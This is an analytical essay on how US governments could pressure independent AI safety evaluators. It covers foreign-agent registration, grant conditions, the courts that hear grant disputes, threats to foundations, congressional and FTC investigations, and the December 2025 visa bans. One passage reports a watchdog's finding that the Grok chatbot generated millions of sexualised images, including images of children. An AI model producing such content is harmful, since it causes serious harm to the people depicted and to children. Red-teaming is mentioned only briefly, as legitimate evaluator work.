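### Three cases under the statute

Suppose the invented evaluator's $3 million contract with the UK government pays it to test whether models can help with cyberattacks and to report the results to London. The UK government is a foreign principal, and the evaluator acts at its request. But sending technical results to a client in London is not an attempt to influence American policy, so the evaluator does not have to register. The contract should also fall outside section 951, which excludes lawful commercial transactions.

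The answer changes if British officials ask the evaluator to show its results to members of Congress and argue for a similar American testing rule, because the evaluator would then be engaging in political activity for a foreign government. The scientific exemption would not cover this lobbying, and the exemption for registered lobbyists would not apply because a foreign government would be the main beneficiary. The department has looked at whether work advances a foreign government's public or political interests, and this work would, though the evaluator might argue that safer models serve Americans more than Britain. The evaluator would have to register or decline that part of the job.

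An evaluator that decides for itself to lobby on the same subject, using money from its American foundation, is an awkward middle case. It is not an agent, because nobody abroad asked it to lobby. To an outsider, however, it looks like one, because British money comes in and lobbying for a British-style rule follows. The evaluator could more easily prove that it is not an agent if its contract excluded American policy work and it kept separate accounts for the lobbying.

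If a philanthropist in Zurich gives the evaluator $1 million for general support, with no instructions, the donor is a foreign principal but has made no order or request and does not direct or control the evaluator. The evaluator can spend the money on policy work, and even lobby for a bill the donor is known to favour, without becoming the donor's agent. On the evidence published so far, the Wyss grant is a gift of this kind. Under the Russian law, the same gift and the same lobbying would have required registration.

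The terms of a grant agreement can turn general support into work done at the donor's request or under its control. A clause requiring the evaluator to publish a policy brief and present it to Congress starts to look like a request, especially if the donor chose the topic. A clause letting the donor approve drafts would look like control. If the evaluator wrote the proposal and the donor only agreed to fund it, the evaluator can more easily argue that it is pursuing its own plan. The donor could lower the risk further by paying only for research.

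Testimony is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a foreign research institute asks the evaluator's director to testify before a Senate committee in support of mandatory audits, and supplies the main arguments. The director accepts no fee and agrees with the arguments. The director may still be the institute's agent, because FARA requires no payment and makes no exception for people who believe what they say. Testimony meant to influence legislation is political activity. If the institute is private, the exemption for registered lobbyists might apply, but only if the director has registered to lobby for the institute. The exemption is unavailable if the institute belongs to a foreign government.

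If FARA applies, the director must include a copy of the latest registration statement in the testimony to the committee. The U.S. Senate's *S. Rep. No. 89-143* (1965) describes the amendments that introduced this rule. The result is different if the committee invites the director independently and the institute merely says it hopes the testimony goes well. An evaluator unsure which description fits can ask the department for an advisory opinion before the hearing. Caplin & Drysdale's index contains 199 opinions that the department has made public. House rules also require private witnesses to report recent foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing, so even a director with no obligations under FARA may have to disclose the UK contract when testifying there.

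## Grants, contracts and donors: pressure through money

A government can pressure an organisation it funds by cancelling a grant, giving the next one to a friendlier recipient, or attaching conditions to the money. It usually doesn't have to prove wrongdoing first, whereas it would to revoke a tax exemption or prosecute an unregistered foreign agent. METR and Redwood get most of their money from private donors, so Washington has little funding to withdraw from them. Officials can pressure such evaluators more effectively by frightening their donors.

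### Conditions on the project and conditions on the recipient

Nobody has to accept a federal grant, and American courts generally tell organisations that dislike the terms to decline the money. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Constitution still limits what the government can demand in return. The government must state its conditions clearly, relate them to the programme's purpose and avoid coercion, and it may not use them to violate other constitutional rights, including the First Amendment right to free speech.

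The courts distinguish between controlling what a grant pays for and controlling what the recipient says with its own money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family planning projects from advocating abortion and made recipients keep those projects physically and financially separate from any abortion advocacy. It upheld the rules because recipients could still advocate abortion through separate programmes. In 1984, by contrast, it had struck down a law that banned editorials by public broadcasters receiving federal grants. Under that law, a station that got 1 percent of its budget from the government could not broadcast an editorial even with private money.

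The leading case on compelled statements is the Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). A 2003 law funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the condition that they not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several American groups challenged only the second requirement. They wanted to stay neutral, partly because a public pledge could make it harder to work with prostitutes.

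The Court struck down the pledge by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and then claim neutrality "on its own time and dime". The government had suggested that groups could express other views through affiliates. Roberts replied that a truly separate affiliate would not speak for the group, while one closely identified with it would make the group look hypocritical.

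Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims. He added that money is fungible, so a grant for AIDS work frees a group's private funds for causes the government opposes. The majority saw no evidence that federal grants would replace private money, but it did not deny that the government can enlist people who already agree with it. So an agency that cannot force an evaluator to endorse its AI policy may still favour applicants who do, and a rejected applicant will rarely be able to prove why it lost.

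Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", because officials can try to define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. The table applies the cases to a hypothetical federal grant for testing AI models.

| Condition | What it controls | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No grant money for policy papers | The funded project | Lawful, as in *Rust* |
| Policy work needs separate accounts and staff | The project's boundary | Probably lawful |
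| No criticism of federal AI policy, whoever pays | The evaluator's other speech | Unlawful, as in the broadcasting case |
| The evaluator must adopt a policy opposing state AI laws | The evaluator's stated beliefs | Unlawful, as in the 2013 case |
| Its London affiliate must adopt that policy | A foreign organisation's stated beliefs | Allowed under the First Amendment |

Even a lawful separation rule could be expensive for a small evaluator, because the people who run its tests often write its policy papers too.

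The result for the London affiliate follows from the Supreme Court's decision in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020). The same American groups asked the Court to free their foreign affiliates from the pledge and lost 5–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organisations are legally distinct. The American groups feared that the public would attribute their affiliates' pledges to them, but Kavanaugh answered that they had chosen to affiliate and could publicly disagree.

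An American evaluator would therefore probably keep more protection if its London office were a branch of the same legal entity. A separate British company might help with tax or employment, but a US agency that funds that company can require it to adopt an official position.

### Cancelled aid and research grants

President Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days when he took office in January 2025. By 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced that the government was cancelling 83 percent of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, about 5,200 contracts. That month the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave in place an order requiring the government to pay for work that recipients had already completed. But in September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion that Congress had approved.

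An Urban Institute survey found that about a third of American nonprofits lost government money, had it delayed or received a stop-work order in the first half of 2025. The cuts were too broad to count as retaliation against particular groups, but they show how fast a government can end funding without accusing a recipient of anything.

The National Science Foundation's cuts are closer to AI evaluation. On 18 April 2025 the agency announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. It cancelled more than 1,000 grants that spring, but many of them concerned diversity in science, so the total greatly overstates the loss to misinformation research. The researchers had generally kept to the terms of their grants, but the agency no longer wanted to fund the subject.

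Evaluators also work on subjects that can fall out of favour, such as models' political bias or ability to persuade voters. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk framework. A federally funded evaluator that tests whether models spread false claims about elections could easily lose its grant after a similar change of policy.

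An executive order of August 2025 gave political appointees more control over who receives new grants. It requires them to check that discretionary awards advance the president's priorities, and bars them from routinely deferring to expert reviewers' recommendations. Agencies must also try to add terms that let them end a grant for convenience, including when the grant no longer fits their priorities. An evaluator that accepts such a term may have weak grounds to sue if the agency uses it to end the grant.

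Retaliation against a particular critic is easier to challenge. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued after the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled seven of its grants, alleging that the department was punishing it for opposing Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s changes to childhood vaccination. On 11 January 2026 a federal district court in Washington granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. An evaluator that loses a grant soon after publishing an embarrassing result could make the same argument, but it would need evidence connecting the two events, such as officials' emails or public statements.

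### Which court can restore a grant

An organisation that loses a federal grant would usually prefer to sue in a federal district court. A district judge can set aside an unlawful agency decision and sometimes order the government to keep paying while the lawsuit continues. But the Tucker Act sends most large contract claims against the government to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but cannot give preliminary relief or order the government to continue funding a grant, according to a post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation.

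The Supreme Court moved many grant disputes towards the claims court in 2025. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, it treated a challenge to cancelled education grants as essentially a contract claim. *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* followed in August, over medical research grants worth about $783 million. The justices were closely split, and Amy Coney Barrett's opinion determined the result. She concluded that a district court could review the agency's guidance on which research to fund, but not the terminations based on it. The other eight justices all disagreed with that division, according to the National Law Review.

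A recipient may therefore need two lawsuits, one against the policy and one for the money. Both Supreme Court decisions were emergency rulings with little explanation. CalMatters (2025) reported that in the April decision the Court used one sentence to explain why the case belonged in the claims court. CalMatters also quoted a lower-court judge who complained about having to reconcile such rulings with older precedent.

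Later cases show that plaintiffs may win a ruling against the government without getting the money it withheld. In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Boston found the administration's 2025 funding pause arbitrary, but held that the district court could not order the government to pay the states what it had withheld, according to Feldesman's *Another Federal Court Kicks Grant Terminations to Court of Federal Claims* (2026). District courts still hear some challenges to general policies. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) reports that a federal court in Illinois kept several states' challenge to a White House budget office directive to end more than $600 million in public health grants.

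Applicants who never received a grant have an even weaker position, but they can sometimes sue. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US*, Chief Judge Moore (2026) allowed more than 300 restaurants and other businesses to sue in the claims court over unpaid applications to a pandemic relief fund. That decision probably won't help many evaluators, because agencies normally have wide discretion over research grants.

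For an evaluator that sues over a lost grant, the delay may matter more than the judgment. If it wins damages two years after losing the grant, the researchers it could not pay will probably have taken other jobs.

### Certifications backed by the False Claims Act

A funding condition can also create a debt much larger than the grant. An executive order of 21 January 2025 requires recipients of federal grants to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. They must also agree that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. A false certification can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets the government recover three times its loss plus penalties. Mintz (2026) warns in *Inside Job* that private parties can also bring these cases and share the proceeds. Mintz is general counsel of the MacArthur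 Foundation but was giving his personal views.

Suppose an evaluator with an annual budget of $20 million accepts a $3 million federal grant and signs the certification. If a court later found the certification knowingly false and treated the whole grant as the government's loss, the evaluator could owe $9 million before penalties, or 45 percent of its budget. The dispute could start over a fellowship programme that the evaluator considered lawful, even one unrelated to the grant.

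Courts have disagreed about this requirement. In April 2025 a federal judge in Chicago barred the Labor Department from enforcing it, partly because it applied to programmes the government did not fund. In February 2026 a federal appeals court in Virginia ruled for the administration in another case, reasoning that the certification only requires recipients to obey existing law. Yet Chief Judge Albert Diaz of that court wrote that the evidence suggested "important programs terminated by keyword", according to excerpts Mintz collected.

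The appeals court's reasoning is sound in principle, since nobody has a right to discriminate illegally at public expense. But the order does not define diversity, equity and inclusion, and officials may interpret the law more broadly than courts eventually do. So a cautious organisation may drop lawful programmes to avoid a fraud case, or refuse federal money.

Mintz also describes a new restriction on federal student loan forgiveness for public service workers. Employees can lose this benefit if officials decide that their employer has a substantial illegal purpose, such as supporting terrorism or helping people break immigration law. Evaluators are unlikely targets, but a government can use a rule like this to make a nonprofit a less attractive employer even if the nonprofit receives no government grants.

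### Threats to foundations

A foundation can stop funding an evaluator for almost any reason, and officials may be able to make foundations nervous without using a formal power. The executive order on diversity programmes directed each federal agency to identify up to nine potential civil investigations, and listed foundations with at least $500 million in assets among the possible targets. A foundation with $500 million has to pay out roughly $25 million a year, so most foundations that could comfortably give a single evaluator $14 million a year meet that threshold.

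In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have raised the tax on private foundations' investment income from 1.39 percent to as much as 10 percent. The top rate would have applied to foundations with at least $5 billion in assets. The Senate removed the increase before the bill became law in July. Under the House bill, a foundation with $10 billion that earned 7 percent would have paid about $70 million a year instead of $9.7 million, a difference of about $60 million that could otherwise fund grants.

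Officials may not legally threaten donors to make them punish someone else's speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA could sue a New York regulator it accused of coercing insurers into ending their business with the group. An evaluator could bring a similar case if officials threatened a foundation that funds it. But it would have to prove the threat, and a foundation that had quietly withdrawn its funding to avoid attention might not want to testify.

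Mintz's advice to foundations suggests how their lawyers weigh this risk. Mintz recommends asking how central a grant is to the foundation's mission, how much of a target the foundation already is, and whether it could withstand an investigation. By these criteria, an evaluator is safer with a foundation that considers AI safety one of its main purposes than with one that supports it as a sideline. Mintz also advises closer checks on grantees' foreign involvement, which could mean more questions for evaluators with British or European contracts, but warns foundations not to obey rules that do not yet exist.

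Mintz gives an example from outside AI. An activist group asked the IRS to investigate scholarship programmes supported by the Gates Foundation and two other foundations, claiming that the programmes excluded people by race. The request apparently led to nothing, partly because the Gates Foundation had already decided to change its programme, but he says it still had a chilling effect on others.

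The reporting on donors' fear is mostly anecdotal. Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits* describes organisations hiring lawyers, considering moving money abroad and creating separate companies for their projects. One nonprofit leader complained that foundations were "keeping their heads down". But the Hill-Snowdon Foundation, a social justice funder, was preparing grants for groups the administration had targeted. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Nonprofits Brace for Trump-Driven Criminal Tax Scrutiny* (2025) found that nonprofits were rechecking how they monitored donations and grants, though this may simply be good management.

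Bloomberg Government's *Tax-Exempts Worry Fresh Scrutiny Will Make Donors Flee* (2026) reports that by June 2026 advocates were warning that the scrutiny could deter donors from legitimate charities. None of these accounts measures how much money donors held back. A fall in total giving would be weak evidence of deterrence, because markets and tax changes also affect donations. A better measure would compare donations to similar grantees, some of which officials attacked and some of which they didn't, before and after the attacks.

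### Coefficient Giving and the rest of AI safety

AI safety has one dominant funder, Coefficient Giving, and its spending has risen quickly while the administration has been threatening other foundations. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

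These figures are strong evidence that the field's largest donor has not broadly pulled back. But the total could rise even if Coefficient avoided a few recipients for political reasons. The figures also don't cover foundations that considered entering the field and decided against it.

Publicly available figures, some of them rough and overlapping, suggest that Coefficient supplied around 70 percent of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2025. Its share may fall to a little over half in 2026 as other funders expand, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI.

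Coefficient's own money is concentrated too. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away for all causes. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, according to its annual letter. An official who wanted to weaken AI safety groups could therefore do more damage by pressuring that couple than by pursuing a dozen evaluators separately.

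Some grants are large enough to determine an organisation's size. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

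Critics have made this concentration a political issue. In November 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, argued that the public's distrust of the technology was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a small circle of donors has spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. The estimate is plausible, since Coefficient's figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million and Weiss-Blatt also counts other donors.

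The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger estimate, claiming that a network centred on Coefficient has already spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the *New York Post*'s presentation of these numbers deceptive. Coefficient's figures support that criticism. Even if the organisation reaches $1 billion in 2026, it will have committed about $1.5 billion to this AI work in three years. Earlier grants and other donors would add to that, but the $5.9 billion is much easier to explain if it includes other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The Bull Moose Project's figure of $611 million for political candidates, undisclosed political spending and AI safety groups is closer to the scale of spending on the AI policy debate.

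A foundation's board may treat a White House adviser's attack as a warning of worse to come, even though criticism of a donor is not a legal action and a large funder should expect questions about its influence.

The government can also reduce donors' wealth without targeting their charities. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, have much of their money in AI. He discusses a scenario in which the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. New donors may be even more exposed. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of their shares. Their gifts could make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but a regulator that damaged Anthropic would also reduce the money available to evaluators.

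### The invented evaluator without its foundation

Suppose the invented evaluator has 50 employees and a $20 million budget, or $400,000 per employee including computing and rent. Suppose also that it needs three months to make cuts after losing a funder. The table compares losing its main foundation with losing its UK government contract.

| | Foundation withdraws | UK contract ends |
|---|---|---|
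| Annual income lost | $14 million | $3 million |
| Annual income left | $6 million | $17 million |
| Shortfall during the first three months | $3.5 million | $750,000 |
| Employees it can then afford | 15 | 42 |

The evaluator could survive the loss of the contract by cutting eight jobs. Some of its costs would also disappear, because it would no longer have to run the tests the UK was paying for. The foundation's grant probably also pays for managers, lawyers and security staff, whom the evaluator needs however few tests it runs. If it lost the grant, it might therefore have to dismiss more than 35 people, and companies might hesitate to give the smaller organization confidential access. Even a 25 percent cut in the grant would cost it $3.5 million, more than the entire contract.

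Losing the foundation would also make the evaluator more dependent on the UK government, whose share of its income would rise from 15 percent to half, just when critics might be asking whether it works for a foreign state.

An evaluator would have a stronger legal claim over a cancelled contract than over a grant that a foundation chose not to renew. If the client were the US government, the evaluator could seek damages in the Court of Federal Claims. A foundation that has signed a multi-year agreement may owe the remaining payments, but few evaluators would want to sue a donor when the field has so few.

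A large foundation could replace the $3 million contract quickly. Coefficient recently approved a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But if the foundation that already funds the evaluator filled the gap, that foundation's share of the budget would rise from 70 to 85 percent. Replacing the $14 million would be much harder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, recommended about $34 million in grants to 89 organisations in 2025, so the evaluator would need roughly 40 percent of that total.

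## Investigations and visa bans: costs imposed before any ruling

A nonprofit under government investigation can lose money, staff and partners before anyone decides whether it broke the law. Officials often need little evidence to start an investigation, and the organisation has to hire lawyers straight away. Since 2023 this has happened to several groups that studied social media companies. Of the nonprofits under investigation, these groups do the work most similar to AI evaluation, because they measured what companies' products did and published results that the companies or their political allies disliked.

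### How an inquiry does damage

When a demand for documents arrives, the organisation must stop deleting messages that might be relevant, since destroying them could be a crime. Its lawyers then search years of email, set aside privileged material such as legal advice, and negotiate with the investigators over the rest. Senior staff have to help, because only they know what the files mean. For an evaluator, one demand could also bring in lawyers from several AI companies, because confidentiality agreements commonly require the holder of a secret to warn its owner before disclosing it.

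Other people have reason to worry even if the organisation never hands anything over. Donors may fear publicity or being investigated themselves. An AI company employee who told a watchdog about a safety problem could lose their job if the messages became public. Partners may stop writing candid emails or stop working with the group. These effects can outlast the inquiry, because officials don't always disclose that they have dropped an investigation they announced.

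### Who can demand documents

Congressional committees, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can issue demands with legal force, while a letter from a member of Congress is only a request.

| Who asks | Type of demand | How a recipient can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Subpoena | Negotiate, or refuse and risk prosecution for contempt |
| FTC | Civil investigative demand | Petition the agency, then fight enforcement in federal court |
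| State attorney general | Subpoena or civil investigative demand | Ask a state court to cancel it, or sue in federal court |

Congressional investigations are the hardest of these to stop. The Constitution protects legislators from lawsuits over their legislative work, so an organisation usually can't ask a judge to block a committee's subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting a nonprofit's records from its bank. A committee could learn about an evaluator's donors in the same way. Someone who defies a subpoena can argue at their contempt trial that it had no legislative purpose or that the questions were irrelevant. That defence has sometimes worked, but anyone who relies on it risks up to a year in jail.

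The FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can issue a civil investigative demand without a judge's approval, but needs a court to enforce it. The recipient normally has 20 days to petition the agency to narrow or cancel the demand. The commissioners decide the petition themselves. Petitions usually become public, so an evaluator that filed one would probably reveal the investigation. Most charities are outside the FTC's enforcement powers, but the agency can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant ones. When it investigates an AI company, it could therefore demand documents from the evaluators that tested the company's models.

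A state attorney general can investigate deceptive fundraising or trade in their state, so a group that raises money nationally may have to deal with dozens of attorneys general. Judges have been more willing to intervene against them. In 2024 a federal court in Washington blocked a demand that the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, had sent to the liberal watchdog Media Matters, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2025.

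### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied how false and abusive material spreads online. During the 2020 election it worked with other researchers to track false claims about voting, and reported some posts to social media platforms. Republicans in Congress alleged that this work helped the government censor Americans. In 2023 a House subcommittee chaired by Jim Jordan subpoenaed the Observatory, on the theory that its research amounted to "the censorship of disfavored speech".

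Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the Observatory lost its funding and leadership and wound down under pressure from the inquiry, broad document demands and private lawsuits. The newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal fees. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the Observatory because of outside pressure, and said the founding grants were running out.

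Both accounts may be true. A research group whose grants are ending needs new donors, and few foundations want to fund a group that has just received a subpoena. No court found that the Observatory had broken the law. Later in June 2024, after most of the Observatory's staff had left, the Supreme Court threw out a related lawsuit against the Biden administration because the plaintiffs could not show that federal pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts.

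Stanford is one of the richest universities in the world, so it could afford the lawyers. An independent evaluator might not be able to, though it also wouldn't belong to a larger institution with other interests to protect.

### Media Matters, NewsGuard and the FTC

In November 2023 Media Matters reported that X, Elon Musk's social network, had shown advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. Several large advertisers stopped buying space. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations. The group laid off at least a dozen employees in 2024. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months.

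The FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand in May 2025, citing a concern that watchdogs and advertisers might have illegally colluded to boycott certain platforms. This was a legitimate subject for the agency to investigate, since competition law forbids some boycotts. In August 2025, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan granted Media Matters a preliminary injunction. According to Techdirt's *Federal Judge Delivers Judicial Smackdown To FTC’s Politically Motivated Attack* (2025), she found that "retaliatory animus", not a genuine competition concern, had motivated the investigation. The FTC appealed.

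Media Matters got its injunction about three months after the FTC's demand, which is fast for a federal lawsuit. The order did not repay its legal fees or bring back the staff it had laid off. Most of its costs came from the private lawsuits, which an injunction against the FTC could not stop.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has a business more like an evaluator's. It sued over an FTC investigation and over the agency's settlement over a merger between advertising companies, which NewsGuard said made it lose customers. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October 2026 about what harm the FTC had caused. Such harm can be hard to prove when customers leave without giving a reason, and an evaluator would have the same difficulty if an agency discouraged AI companies from hiring it.

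### The December 2025 visa bans

Immigration law gives the US government a way to pressure foreign researchers even if they have no American donors or tax exemption to lose. The secretary of state can bar a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy, or declare a foreign resident deportable on similar grounds. The law generally forbids using these powers against people for opinions or associations that would be lawful in the United States. But the secretary can override that protection by personally finding that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and notifying Congress.

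On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who censor Americans. An internal memorandum also covered anyone "complicit in" censorship, along with their immediate families. That December the State Department told consular officers to search the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of applicants for H-1B visas, which many technology workers use. Officers were to try to refuse visas to applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety. An AI evaluator that tried to hire a foreign engineer from a company's trust and safety team could therefore have had the engineer's visa refused, even if the evaluator had never commented on free speech.

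The European Commission fined X roughly $140 million on 5 December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, which Rubio called an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under European law.
- Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which publishes research on hate and disinformation and presses advertisers to act on it.
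- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index published ratings of how likely news sites were to spread disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps victims of online abuse.

Ahmed had the most to lose, because he lives in Washington as a permanent resident and, by his account, his wife and child are American citizens. Rubio had already declared him deportable without warning him. On 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Singh and Raymond (2026) reported in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him* that Judge Loretta Preska dismissed his lawsuit on 8 September 2026. She thought he "very well may have valid causes of action" but concluded that a recent appeals ruling left her no jurisdiction to hear them.

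She was probably referring to a 21 July decision about Mohsen Mahdawi, a pro-Palestinian activist. Sundaram (2026) reported in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention* that the appeals court in New York sent his claims to immigration court. Preska left the order protecting Ahmed in force for five business days. CCDH asked her to extend it, according to *We will not be silenced* (Sarah K, 2026).

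CCDH also tests AI products. Ahmed said its 2026 research found that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, generated three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. CCDH published that finding after Rubio's decision, so it cannot have caused the ban. But a foreign evaluator that published a similar result might reasonably wonder how American officials would react.

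The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a US nonprofit with about 500 members in 47 countries, had more success than Ahmed. It sued on 9 March 2026 to challenge the visa policy as a whole, and on 14 July Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment. He agreed that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech, and called Breton "at most a closer case". A government lawyer had assured him that people who only advocate content moderation had "nothing to fear". But the government could not connect the four private campaigners to any use of foreign state power, and Boasberg refused to accept a limit that the government had not followed in practice.

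The Coalition could challenge the policy because it had suffered harm of its own. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recorded that the Coalition had suspended in-person events in the United States and planned an extra summit to protect its foreign members. Some members had stopped contributing to its reports, and American members were losing foreign collaborators. Melford said in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* that she had cancelled meetings with colleagues and funders.

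An American evaluator with foreign staff could make a similar claim against a general policy. That claim might not protect a particular employee, since Boasberg did not decide whether the government could exclude or deport any of the five. He also refused to bar the government from retaliating against the Coalition's members for suing. He found their fear understandable but required a more concrete threat.

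### The Singham subpoenas and the Southern Poverty Law Center

Technology watchdogs have had some success arguing that the government was punishing their speech. Two other recent cases are harder to judge because officials make specific allegations about money.

On 21 July 2026 the House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed Manolo De Los Santos, who runs The People's Forum, a left-wing activist group in New York. The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, wants the group's contracts and communications with foreign entities, and information on its donors, its grant recipients and its dealings with Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whose network has also campaigned against American AI infrastructure. *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* (Sundaram, 2026) reported that Smith had already requested documents in September 2025 and May 2026, and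 issued the subpoena after the group's lawyers objected.

Smith says the committee needs to know "whether existing legal standards governing tax-exempt status adequately account for foreign influence". He cites a Fox News report that more than $22 million from a fund Singham controlled reached the group between 2017 and 2022. De Los Santos calls the inquiry a witch hunt. BreakThrough News, a media outlet in the same network, also received a subpoena. *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (Dorgan, 2026) reports that by late August both groups were arguing that the subpoenas violate the First Amendment.

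The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist groups, faces a criminal trial. Prosecutors allege that it defrauded donors by not telling them it would use their money to pay informants inside those groups. It pleaded not guilty on 7 July 2026 (ABC News, *Southern Poverty Law Centers pleads not guilty in federal fraud case*, 2026). The SPLC argued that the prosecution was vindictive, but a federal judge in Alabama ruled on 7 August that it had not shown the necessary animus (Law360, *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*). All 11 counts will therefore go ahead (Knowles, *Federal judge rejects SPLC bid to dismiss DOJ criminal case*, 2026).

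The Justice Department then charged Heidi Beirich, a former SPLC employee, with fraud and money laundering conspiracy, and she pleaded not guilty (Deese (2026), in *Former SPLC chief financial officer pleads not guilty in donor fraud case*). That title calls her a former chief financial officer, but Law360's *Ex-SPLC Employee Charged In Feds' Informant Pay Case* describes her as a former director who allegedly oversaw the payments. By 1 September the judge had refused to try the SPLC separately from her, which delayed the trial (O'Neil (2026), in *Judge rejects SPLC motion to sever its case from former CFO*).

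The SPLC's supporters can point out that paying informants is an obvious way to learn what violent groups are planning. The question for the jury is whether the SPLC deceived its donors about the payments. Olson, who has criticised other federal action against nonprofits, says the allegations are unlikely to have a parallel at most groups. Still, evaluators do things that would surprise a donor, such as paying hackers to break a model's safeguards or asking a model for help with a biological weapon. Evaluators can guard against a similar accusation by describing this work in general terms when they raise money.

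### Both parties use these powers

In 2023 New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, a Democrat, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a Christian group that runs pregnancy centres and opposes abortion. He was investigating whether it had misled clients and donors, and asked for years of records, including donors' identities. First Choice sued in federal court, but lower courts told it to wait until a state court had enforced the subpoena. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Platkin*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the group did not have to wait. An evaluator could rely on that ruling if a state attorney general of either party demanded its donors' names.

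Olson lists other cases that Cato has followed, from California and New York on the left and from Missouri's attorney general on the right. The New York case shows that an official who is hostile to an organisation can still be right about its accounts. Attorney General Letitia James, a Democrat who had called the National Rifle Association a terrorist organisation while running for office, sued in 2020 to dissolve it. A judge refused to allow dissolution, but in 2024 a jury found that the group's longtime leader had misspent millions of dollars of its money.

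Politically opposed donors sometimes defend each other for this reason. Lawson Bader, who runs the conservative fund DonorsTrust, has publicly opposed investigating Open Society and other liberal foundations without evidence that they broke the law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. A House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, so Smith's subpoenas will lapse unless the new committee reissues them. In an earlier case, a House committee began investigating in 2018 whether four environmental groups should register as foreign agents, and ICNL notes that the investigation stopped when Democrats took over the House in 2019.

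Evaluators could still face investigations after January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) says Democrats plan to examine private organisations' dealings with the Trump administration and have already asked technology companies about their military AI contracts. An evaluator that tests models for the government could be asked for its messages with officials, especially if its results favoured a company close to the White House.

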